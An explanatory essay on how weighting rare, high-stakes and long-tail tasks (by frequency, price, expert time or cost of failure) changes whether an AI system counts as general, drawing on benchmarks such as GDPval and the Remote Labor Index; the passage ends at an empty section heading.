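# Weighting rare, high-stakes and long-tail tasks when judging whether AI is general

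## What weighting means when a set of tasks decides whether an AI is general

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the whole range of mental work that people do, rather than a single job such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Researchers have never agreed on an exact definition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight things that people in machine learning mean by "generality", including the variety of tasks a system can do and its performance on data it was not trained on. Majumdar (2026) observes in *The Relativity of AGI* that, in practice, evaluators often treat high scores on many tasks as a stand-in for generality. They give the system a set of tasks, which psychologists call a battery, and score its performance.

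Choosing a set of tasks leaves open how much each task should count. Someone seeking medical help might ask an AI system for a letter to an insurer, advice about a cough, a diagnosis of a disease that most doctors never see, or help during a suicidal crisis. A system could be excellent at the first two and poor at the last two. Whether it then counts as general depends on how much weight the diagnosis and the crisis get, and people who agree on every score can still disagree about the weights.

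### From a set of tasks to a verdict

Turning a battery into a verdict takes four steps:

1. Choose the tasks, and usually sort them into task types, meaning groups that the battery treats as one kind of task.
2. Score the system on each type, most simply by the share of attempts that succeed.
3. Combine the scores.
4. Compare the result with a human standard.

The usual method for the third step is a weighted sum:

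S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Each s is the system's score on one task type, from 0 to 1. Each w is that type's weight, meaning its share of the total score. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, calls this formula "average-case performance" and reads each weight as the probability of meeting that task. The battery in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) has the same structure. Its tasks are sorted into families, with family weights that can add up to 1, and each task has a target quality.

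The scores need a common scale before anyone adds them up, because differences in units act as unintended weights. Hernández-Orallo notes that if one problem is scored from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10,000, the second will dominate the total.

A weighted sum is a compensatory score, meaning that strength on one task type can make up for weakness on another. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building country rankings, points out that the weights in such a sum work as exchange rates, although designers tend to think of them as measures of importance. If letters have a weight of 0.5 and crisis calls 0.1, one extra point on letters cancels a loss of five points on crisis calls, even if the designer believes that nothing about a letter could make up for a mishandled crisis.

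Designers who dislike that trade can take the lowest score as the total, which is worst-case scoring, or use an average that penalizes low scores more heavily than the ordinary one does. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses such an average to rate how well an AI system's abilities fit a job. Its formula has a single setting that runs from ordinary averaging, through the geometric mean (which the paper uses), to the weakest ability alone. Designers can also keep the sum and add a pass mark, a minimum score that the system must reach on a task type whatever its other scores are.

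The comparison in the fourth step needs a specific group of humans. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) suggest a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks under the same conditions. They then calculate the percentage of those people the system beats on each of ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. The result is a profile of separate scores with no total. In their view a system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness.

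A profile still requires weighting. Each faculty needs an overall score that combines many tasks, and anyone who wants a yes-or-no verdict must decide which gaps matter. One way is to measure breadth, the weighted share of task types on which the system reaches the human standard. Majumdar's first condition for AGI is similar in form. It requires the system to reach a set level, with high probability, on a task drawn at random from the chosen distribution.

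### Every battery has weights

A designer cannot avoid weighting tasks, even if they would rather take no view on importance. A task outside the battery has a weight of zero, since the system could fail it every time without changing S.

A field of work can end up with almost no weight in existing tests without anyone having argued that it should. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched the tasks in 43 benchmarks for AI agents (systems that act step by step in a browser or another environment) to a US government database of occupations. Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the work domains in the database, but their tasks clustered heavily in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70%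 of legal work is digital. Wang and colleagues attribute the skew mostly to benchmark builders favouring tasks that are easy to specify and check.

Sometimes the omission is deliberate, as when the Levels of AGI framework leaves out physical tasks. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, by contrast, proposed a test consisting only of a physical task, in which the machine must go into an average American home and make coffee. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that including or excluding such tasks is always partly a judgement about which tasks are valuable, even when the designer presents it as a technical matter.

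The OECD handbook points out that equal weighting is still weighting, and that its effect depends on how the designer has grouped the items. If a battery has thirty types of programming task and one type of crisis call, equal weights give the crisis call about 3% of the total. Merging the programming tasks into one type raises the crisis call's share to half.

Majumdar proves that the same system can satisfy a definition of AGI under one distribution of tasks and fail it under another. The proof puts all the weight first on a task the system does well, then on one it does badly. So, at least for definitions that depend on a task distribution, "general" has no fixed meaning until somebody states the weights. The proof doesn't show that the weights sensible people would choose lead to different verdicts, because nobody proposes putting all the weight on one hand-picked task.

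### Rare, high-stakes and long-tail

"Rare", "high-stakes" and "long-tail" describe different properties, and a task can have one without the others. Discussions of weighting often treat the three words as if they described the same tasks.

A task is rare when it seldom comes up in a particular setting. Crisis calls, for example, are rare for a general medical assistant but routine for a suicide hotline.

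A task is high-stakes when doing it badly causes a large loss, however often the task comes up. Working out a child's dose of a common painkiller is an everyday task with high stakes, while translating a thank-you card into Faroese is a rare task with hardly any.

The long tail of a whole collection of tasks consists of the many kinds of task that are each rare but may together be a large share of what people ask for. Suppose a system receives 10,000 requests, and 2,000 kinds of request appear exactly twice each. Each of those kinds is 0.02% of the requests, but together they make up 40%.

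Changing the weights affects rare, high-stakes and long-tail tasks differently. Weighting by frequency nearly erases a single rare task, but it can give a long tail a great deal of weight if the battery samples the tail. Adding weight for high stakes makes the crisis call count for more but doesn't help the Faroese card. The effect also depends on how tasks are sorted into types. Ninety unfamiliar diagnoses may be ninety different diseases, but a battery that groups them under one heading records one rare task type, whereas a finer sorting would show them as part of a long tail.

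### Importance weight and evidence weight

A task can deserve a large weight for two separate reasons. It deserves a large importance weight if it matters a great deal whether the system does it well, and a large evidence weight if the result is strong evidence of what else the system can do. Handling a crisis call would deserve importance weight even if success on it predicted nothing else. An abstract puzzle that nobody needs solved could deserve evidence weight if the systems that solve it also turn out to cope with unfamiliar diseases.

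Importance is itself hard to define. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees to choose the five most important of 18 work activities in their own jobs and rank them. They scored any activity a respondent left out as zero. Checking ranked third overall and took 10.2 hours a week. Using a computer ranked fifth, although it took 15.7 hours, more than any other activity. A test battery weighted by time spent would rank using a computer above checking.

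A task's evidence weight depends on what the rest of the battery already shows, and redundancy is the clearest case. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) had to deal with it in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which reanalyses data from METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of software tasks an AI system can complete half the time. METR's 228 tasks fall into 79 families of related tasks. Nguyen and Fithian compare three ways of weighting them when scoring a statistical model's predictions. Weighting every task equally gives a family of sixteen tasks sixteen times the weight of a family with one. Weighting every family equally gives both families the same weight. METR's compromise divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so the larger family gets four times the weight of the smaller.

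Repeat runs of the same task also add less information than they seem to. A simple model that treated one AI system's attempts at one task as independent predicted that about 60% of these sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%. One of Nguyen and Fithian's models gives less weight to system-task pairs with many runs.

That discount shouldn't carry over to importance. The OECD handbook describes an index of business readiness for the internet in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. The second figure adds little statistically, but whether it should count for less depends on whether the two measure different things that people care about, and a correlation can't settle that. Likewise, if scores on crisis calls always tracked scores on ordinary conversation, testers could learn most of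 what they need from the conversations, but a failed crisis call would do just as much harm.

Hernández-Orallo defines a benchmark by its list of problems and their weights, and treats the choice of which problems to run as a separate matter of efficient sampling. In one of his examples, the tester sorts 300 exercises into five clusters of unequal size, runs ten from each, and multiplies the results by cluster size to recover the intended total. In the same way, a tester could run 500 simulated crisis calls to get a precise score and still make that score count for 0.1% of the total, or 80%.

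### One medical assistant, six totals

The following example uses invented figures, including those in the table, to show the effect of the weights. An AI medical assistant does 10,000 jobs a year, of four types.

| Task type | Jobs a year | Done well | Price paid per job | Expert hours per job | Loss per failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Letters | 7,000 | 99% | $10 | 0.1 | $20 |
| Common complaints | 2,900 | 95% | $60 | 0.25 | $200 |
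| Unfamiliar diagnoses | 90 | 60% | $300 | 5 | $20,000 |
| Crisis calls | 10 | 50% | $100 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

Start with frequency. Letters are 70% of the jobs, common complaints 29%, unfamiliar diagnoses 0.9% and crisis calls 0.1%. The weighted sum is 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.29 × 0.95 + 0.009 × 0.60 + 0.001 × 0.50 = 0.9744, or 97.4%. The other rules use the same formula and the same four scores, with different weights:

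| Rule for the weights | Letters | Common complaints | Unfamiliar diagnoses | Crisis calls | Total score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Frequency | 70% | 29% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 97.4% |
| Price × frequency | 25.7% | 64.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 92.4% |
| Equal by type | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 76.0% |
| Expert hours per job | 1.6% | 3.9% | 78.7% | 15.7% | 60.4% |
| Loss × frequency | 1.1% | 4.6% | 14.4% | 79.9% | 54.1% |
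| Worst type only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

Weighting by price times frequency gives 92.4%, because customers pay $272,000 a year in total and $251,300 of that is for jobs the assistant does well. Equal weighting gives 76%, the average of 99, 95, 60 and 50. Weighting by expert hours gives 60.4%, because one job of each type adds up to 6.35 hours of expert work, and multiplying each type's hours by its success rate gives 3.84 hours. Weighting by loss times frequency gives 54.1%, because a year in which every job failed would cost $12.52 million, and the assistant's successes avoid $6.77 million of that.

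Small decisions within a rule can also change the total. The expert-hours row leaves out how often each job comes up. Multiplying the hours by the number of jobs raises the total from 60.4% to 87.9%.

Crisis calls count least of the four types when weighted by price and most when weighted by loss. The ten calls bring in $1,000 out of $272,000, and each earns a third of what an unfamiliar diagnosis earns. But they account for $10 million of the $12.52 million in losses, more than the other three types together. Both sets of figures can be accurate, because what a customer pays for a call is different from the loss when the call goes wrong.

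The assistant fails 256 jobs a year: 70 letters, 145 common complaints, 36 unfamiliar diagnoses and 5 crisis calls. The five failed crisis calls cause $5 million of the $5.75 million in losses, but under frequency weights, five more successful letters would exactly offset their effect on the score.

Whatever the weights, the assistant's total would fall between 50% and 99%, its worst and best scores. Majumdar proves more generally that, for any finite set of tasks, the lowest total any weighting can produce is the score on the worst task. Within those limits, the weights can change the verdict. If the clinic had decided that 90% counts as human-level, the assistant would pass under the first two rules and fail under the other four. A human doctor's total would also change with the weights, so a fair comparison would apply the same formula to the doctor's scores.

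The main proposals for judging generality differ in how they weight tasks. The simplest weights tasks by how often they come up in real use. Another weights them by economic value, as OpenAI does when it defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work". Some proposals give more weight to harder tasks, and one possible measure of difficulty is how many hours an expert needs. Others sort tasks into types and weight every type equally, however common it is. The remaining proposals focus on the consequences of failure, and either give high-stakes tasks extra weight or set a pass mark for them that good performance on other tasks cannot offset.

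## Counting tasks by how often they come up

The simplest proposal weights each task by its share of the requests a system receives. The weighted sum is then the probability that the system succeeds on the next request, so a score of 97% means we can expect about 97 of the next 100 requests to succeed. A total that weights each task type equally gives this probability only if the types are equally common.

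Frequency weights also spare the designer from having to decide which tasks matter, or even list the task types. A tester can draw 1,000 requests at random from a record of use and count the successes. Random sampling applies the weights automatically, because common tasks appear in the sample more often than rare ones. If "general" means that people can give a system whatever task comes up next, this score measures how general the system is.

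### What the records contain

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an Economic Index of what people use Claude for. The newest edition, from June 2026, sorts conversations by the kind of output the user gets (Anthropic, 2026). Explanations are the most common, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

The latest figures on concentration come from the March 2026 edition, for which Anthropic (2026) matched conversations to tasks in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of use on the Claude.ai website in February, down from 24% in November 2025. On the interface that developers use to build Claude into their own software, the top ten made up 33%. Anthropic counted more than 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai in the November data, so a long tail of about 3,000 tasks made up the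 other 76%.

The newest OpenAI study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking are the most common uses among individual users generally.

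Weights from such records depend on when the company collects the data, what it counts and how its software divides up work. Personal use of Claude rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a public dataset on ChatGPT, omits company accounts and the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI warns that it probably under-represents business and technical use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, splits a job into many small calls to the model, which Anthropic's classifier labels as distinct tasks. A redesign of the tool could therefore change the weights even if programmers wanted the same work done.

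### The long tail and the single rare task

A system that masters the common requests and fails everything else can get a high frequency-weighted score only if the tail makes up a small share of the traffic.

Zipf's law, a pattern best known from word counts, gives a rough idea. With an exponent of 1, the second most common kind of task comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The share of all occurrences that goes to the top k kinds out of N is then

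(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)

If there are a million kinds of task and each kind's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, the 1,000 most common kinds account for 52% of occurrences (7.49/14.39). The other 999,000 kinds account for 48%, though each makes up less than 0.007%. A system that handled the top 1,000 perfectly and failed at all the rest would score 52%.

That penalty disappears if the test battery leaves out the tail. If a designer writes one test for each of the 1,000 most common kinds of request and weights the tests by frequency, the same system would score 100%. A random sample of 1,000 requests would include about 480 from the tail, nearly all of different kinds.

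The result is sensitive to the exponent. The top 1,000 kinds of task account for about 82% of occurrences with an exponent of 1.2, but only about 21% with 0.8. Real use also doesn't have to follow Zipf's law. With 3,000 tasks and an exponent of 1, the law predicts that the ten most common would account for 34% of use. On Claude.ai they accounted for 24% in November 2025, so use there was less concentrated at the top, at least when sorted into O\*NET's fairly broad tasks.

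Suicidal crises are the clearest example of a single rare type of task. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent appear in 0.05% of messages.

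Suppose an assistant answers 99% of the messages outside that 0.05% well. If it also answers every message in the 0.05% well, it scores 99.00%. If it fails them all, it scores 98.95%. Counting users instead of messages triples the weight of that 0.05%, but complete failure still lowers the score by only 0.15 points.

These estimates are uncertain, and OpenAI says they may change materially as its methods improve. One reason is that a detector for something so rare can easily produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a million messages include 500 with real signs of suicidal thinking. A detector that catches all 500 but also flags one in every 1,000 ordinary messages will report about 1,500, three times the true number. Even that error matters little under frequency weights, because failing on all such messages would lower the score by 0.15 points instead of 0.05.

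OpenAI uses ordinary traffic to judge how its models handle these conversations. Before releasing a model, it also tests especially difficult or high-risk cases, chosen because they are likely to produce bad answers, and it cautions that the error rates on these tests don't represent average use. Everyday chats can be a poor guide to whether a fix has worked. When OpenAI tested "safety summaries", part of its work on recognizing danger that becomes clear only over time, users had no meaningful preference in everyday chats between responses with the summaries and responses without them. This suggests the summaries don't make ordinary chats worse, but it doesn't show whether they help the people they are meant for.

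### Gans's bridge

Frequency weighting can also correct an average that makes a system look too reliable. The economist Joshua Gans (2026) explains how with a toy example in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. The range of possible tasks is a river, and the tasks an AI can answer correctly are the pylons of a bridge across it. Between pylons, the AI guesses from the nearest tasks it knows. Its guesses are less reliable over longer gaps, where the planks sag more.

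Suppose a bridge's spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets (2 + 8) ÷ 2 = 5 metres. Someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A point picked at random is more likely to land in a long span than in a short one because the long span takes up more room. A walker who considers anything over 6 metres unsafe would be misled by the engineer's average.

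In the full model, the pylons fall at random along a line, with an average density of λ per unit of length. The average gap is 1/λ, but the gap containing a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. Since the AI's mean squared error within a gap is one sixth of the gap's length, the error a user should expect is twice the average across gaps. More knowledge doesn't remove this discrepancy. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer ones. Gans thinks this helps explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise.

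A benchmark with one item for each region of the task range, however wide the region, resembles the engineer's average and will understate how often users meet weak spots. This counts in favour of frequency weighting, because the walker's 6.8 metres is itself a frequency-weighted average. Existing benchmarks may not make the engineer's mistake, since items spread evenly along the river would also give 6.8 metres. The river model can't settle this, but researchers could test it by comparing an AI model's benchmark profile with the strengths and weaknesses its users perceive, as Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They note that a mismatch could mean that the benchmark misrepresents real tasks or that users are bad at prompting.

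The doubling also assumes that users' tasks fall evenly across the range. If 80% of them fell on the short spans, the average span users crossed would be 3.2 metres, and the engineer's figure of 5 metres would be too pessimistic. Gans considers an extreme case in which a user can see the pylons, crosses the 2-metre spans and avoids the 8-metre ones. A record of that user's crossings would contain no dangerous spans.

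### Whether use follows ability

Users learn from experience which tasks an AI does badly. If they stop bringing it those tasks, the tasks drop out of the usage record, and weights based on that record overstate how general the system is.

There is decent evidence that something like this happens. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), released in November, analyses about 207,000 research sessions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) gives its figures for three research activities, alongside Anthropic's estimates of how researchers spend their time:

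| Activity | Researchers' time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, who ranked ideas and hypotheses first in importance to research results and data gathering second. Use of Claude tracked a rating of AI's ability at each task rather than the task's importance. Tasks in the top fifth for ability made up about twice as large a share of Claude use as of researchers' time, and four times as large a share of Claude Code use. The bottom fifth, which includes most physical tasks, accounted for hardly any use, according to a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026).

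According to the same summary, a language model assigned the ability ratings, so they aren't measured success rates. The analysis also compares sessions with hours, though a session can replace five minutes or a week of work. Lack of ability isn't the only possible explanation for the gaps. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic suggests some scientists prefer to come up with ideas themselves, and that idea generation may be hidden in sessions labelled as something else. In a separate sample from Claude Science, another Anthropic product, ideas and hypotheses made up 8% of sessions, slightly more than their share of researchers' time.

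Tracking usage over time avoids the problem of comparing sessions with hours. After OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026, the share of ChatGPT messages involving pictures and other media rose to 7.8%, the company reported in August. The new model probably made ChatGPT good enough to be worth asking for pictures, since people's need for them is unlikely to have changed that much in a few months.

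Experienced users may also be choosing their tasks better. Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 with further controls, such as model and country. Choice of task seems to explain some of the difference but not most of it. Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded, and the data did not include people who had given up on it. Their absence also affects weighting, because when people leave because the system fails at their work, that work is no longer counted.

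Using data that Anthropic made available to outside researchers, the Social and Language Technologies Lab found that people bring high-stakes work to AI more than earlier research had suggested. This weakens the idea that people keep consequential tasks for themselves. It doesn't show that they bring tasks the AI is bad at, because a high-stakes task can be easy for the AI.

Selection of this kind can distort a score badly. Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of drafting tasks and 50% of planning tasks (invented figures). If people's work contains equal numbers of each, the system's score weighted by their work is 72.5%. If they have learned to bring it four drafting tasks for every planning task, its score weighted by use is 86%. Now suppose the system improves to 70% on planning, and people respond by bringing it equal numbers of both. Its score weighted by use falls to 82.5%, although it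 has got better at planning and no worse at drafting.

The 86% was still a correct forecast for the people who were using the system at the time. The objection is therefore only to using it to judge generality, which has to cover tasks that people have learned not to bring to the system. A designer can hold the weights fixed from one version to the next so that scores don't fall when systems improve, but the weights then describe what people asked of an older system. Morris and colleagues have a similar objection to capability profiles based on actual use, which they expect to be unstable and always out of date.

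### Weights from human work

A defender of frequency weighting can reply that the weights should come from what people do, whether or not they use AI for it. O\*NET describes work across the US economy, and ESCO, the European Commission's catalogue, lists about 14,000 skills. Researchers could combine such catalogues with employment figures to get weights that don't depend on what any AI system can do.

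Weighting tasks by employment instead of Claude use would change the weights a lot. According to Anthropic's June report, computing and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude use but 4% of US employment. Management accounts for 4% of Claude sessions and 7% of employment. Transport, food preparation and construction would all gain weight, so the designer would have to decide whether a system without a body should lose points for being unable to do physical tasks such as bricklaying.

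Weighting tasks by records of human work avoids flattering AI, but those records have gaps. They cover jobs, while OpenAI estimates that about 70% of consumer ChatGPT use is unrelated to work. Comforting a friend or working out whether a child's rash needs a doctor would get no weight unless somebody does it for pay. Employment figures also count workers, so they give little indication of how often each task within a job comes up. Estimates of each job's share of employment differ too. Wang and colleagues put computing and mathematics at 7.6% of US employment, nearly double Anthropic's figure.

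Morris and colleagues add that a full list of skills may be too long to test, while a shorter one needs a principle for choosing which skills to keep. They also expect lists of professional skills to change as AI changes education and employment, so records of human work won't stay independent of AI for long. Weighting tasks by how often they come up in human work would also give almost no weight to a disease that most doctors never see, because it is as rare in their caseloads as in the requests an AI receives.

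## Counting tasks by their economic value

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On the most natural reading, each kind of work is weighted by how much people spend on it, which is its price multiplied by how often they buy it. The weighted sum is then the share of spending that goes to work the system can do well enough, and "most" means that share must be more than half.

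### The case for prices

The best argument for economic weights is that prices combine many people's judgements of what matters. A patient who pays $300 for a diagnosis has decided that it is worth more than anything else $300 would buy, and the specialist has decided that $300 is worth the time. Someone designing a test battery knows much less about either decision, but can use prices to draw on millions of such decisions instead of relying on a personal view.

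Weighting tasks by price also avoids a weakness of usage records. If people stop bringing some kind of work to an AI but still pay someone else to do it, that work keeps its weight. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which introduces OpenAI's set of professional tasks, makes the related argument that adoption and usage figures lag behind what AI can do, because new technologies can take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did. Testing AI on paid work can show what it could do before employers start using it for that work.

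The result is also relevant to automation. If a system can do work that accounts for 60% of a country's wages, workers, employers and governments have reason to care, whether or not anyone calls it general.

Weighting tasks by price can give a rare task more influence if it is expensive. The median task in GDPval is worth $147 and the most expensive is worth $32,029, so the most expensive task would count as much as about 218 median tasks.

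### How GDPval picks and weights its tasks

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) ties GDPval to the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, but sets no score at which a model would count as AGI. The designers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

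Professionals then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on their own work. OpenAI has published five per occupation, or 220. Graders from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without being told which is which, and the usual score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 led the original results with 47.6%. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

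Each GDPval task also has a dollar value, which is the time a professional needs multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage, but that value doesn't affect the score. Economic value only determines which occupations are included. After that, every task counts equally and every occupation has the same number of tasks, so each of the 44 occupations has 2.3% of the weight. Weighting by dollar value would probably have lowered the 2025 scores, because the models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, which tend to be worth more.

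The dollar values also leave out the damage that bad work can do. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, when estimating how much money AI could save, that catastrophic mistakes "can be disproportionately expensive in some domains". They asked experts to rate GPT-5's work on tasks where it had lost to the human professional. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% were "catastrophic", which covered anything from insulting a customer to giving a wrong diagnosis or advice that would cause physical harm. GPT-5 lost on at most 61% of tasks, so catastrophic failures made up no more than about 1.8% of its work.

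Even a low rate of catastrophic mistakes could cancel the savings from using GPT-5. A professional who tries GPT-5 once, checks the result and redoes the work if necessary spends about $306 per task on average, compared with $361 for working alone. Suppose 1.8% of GPT-5's deliverables contain a catastrophic mistake and the professional misses one in ten of them. The $55 saving then disappears if each missed mistake costs about $30,000, which is plausible for a wrong diagnosis but not for an insulted customer. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the possibility that the professional's own work is bad.

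### Projects and dollars in the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses the prices people charged for 240 freelance projects, such as product animations, floor plans and music arrangements. It also includes the finished work. The mean price is $633 and the median is $200. The reported total is $143,991, slightly less than 240 times the mean.

The main score is the automation rate, the share of projects on which human evaluators judge that the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. This counts a $50 project the same as a $5,000 one. A second score, dollars earned, adds up the prices of the projects the AI completes. The appendix gives both for the agents tested in 2025:

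| Agent | Projects automated | Share of projects | Dollars earned | Share of dollars |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

Every agent's share of the dollars earned was less than half its share of the projects completed. Manus's six successes had an average price of $287, above the median, so the agents weren't confined to trivial work. But they didn't complete the expensive projects that pull the mean up to $633. GPT-5 completed one project fewer than Grok 4 but earned $322 more.

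With so few successes, these rankings could easily have come out differently. The most expensive projects cost over $10,000, so one more success could have taken any of these agents from around 1% of the dollars to about 8%. Weighting by price generally makes scores noisier, because a few expensive tasks account for much of the total. To estimate the equivalent number of equally weighted tasks, a standard approximation divides the number of tasks by 1 + (standard deviation ÷ mean)², using the mean and standard deviation of the weights. GDPval's 220 public tasks have a mean value of $398 and a standard deviation of $599, so a value-weighted score on all 220 would be about as noisy as an equally weighted score on 67.

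Automation rates have risen quickly since October 2025, when the best was 2.5%. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or 38 of the 240 projects. In November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. Part of the rise comes from giving the agents more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little useful software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized the work before submission.

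It isn't clear whether dollars earned have kept pace with automation rates. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, defines dollars earned but in July listed only automation rates. The Center for AI Safety found that the newer agents' success rates didn't fall as projects got longer. Longer projects usually cost more, so this is indirect evidence that the gap has narrowed.

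Even a perfect score would leave a lot of paid work untested. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see results. Their final set covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the freelance site where they found most of the projects. Brand and Burnham point out that the tasks in both batteries are self-contained and come with clear instructions and the necessary files. They expect high scores to mean that professionals delegate more and spend more time planning and checking, not that AI has taken over whole jobs.

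### What economic weights do to the results

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, scored the same AI models with and without economic weights. Their battery has 100 office tasks, such as reformatting a report or working out a payroll, that take a junior worker 2.3 hours on average. They report one total that counts tasks equally, one weighted by human working time and one weighted by price. Converted to percentages of the maximum, the results are:

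| | Equal weights | Weighted by time | Weighted by price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best human attempt | 27.8% | 23.4% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9% | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5% | 14.9% | 15.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | 13.5% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8% | 13.3% | 11.2% |

GLM-5.2 ranks first when tasks are weighted equally, fourth when they are weighted by time and third when they are weighted by price. Qwen3.7-Plus leads under both time and price weights, and MiniMax M3 rises from last to third under time weights. The top three models are within a point of each other under equal weights, so small changes can reorder them. Human workers lead by a wide margin under all three rules, so the choice of rule doesn't change the conclusion about whether these models match a junior office worker.

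These prices are a weaker guide to what people value than supporters of price weighting assume. Only about 20% of the prices were based on similar outsourced work. For the rest, Zhou and colleagues averaged three experts' estimates after dropping clear outliers. Prices also reflect local wages and seniority. The OmegaUse tasks, priced in Chinese yuan, work out at about $3 an hour, while GDPval's public tasks work out at $42. If the two sets of tasks were merged and weighted by price, an hour of GDPval work would count fourteen times as much as an hour of OmegaUse work.

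Tasks can also be weighted by the size of each part of the economy. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) did this with GDPval's 220 public tasks in *Joules-to-GDP*, a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy. They gave each sector its share of GDP, then divided that share among the sector's tested occupations by employment. They argue that equal weights would reflect how OpenAI sampled the tasks rather than the size of each sector. In GDPval, police supervisors and private investigators, who number about 190,000, together have 4.5% of the weight, twice as much as 1.65 million software developers. The new weights give police supervisors and private investigators 1.6% together and software developers 3.2%.

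Weighting by economic value changes the results a great deal for some kinds of work. The open-weight model GLM 5.2 matched or beat the expert on 80% of tasks for nurse practitioners, 60% for pharmacists and 20% for registered nurses. The plain average is 53%, but the weighted average is 28% because there are far more registered nurses. Each occupation has only five tasks, so the 20% for registered nurses represents one success. Across all 44 occupations, the changes almost exactly cancel out. GLM 5.2 succeeds on 58.2% of tasks under equal weights and 58.0% when the results for each category are combined using the GDP weights.

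Zeinali and colleagues left wages out of these weights because wages already determine each task's dollar value, and including them again would have counted high pay twice.

### What a price leaves out

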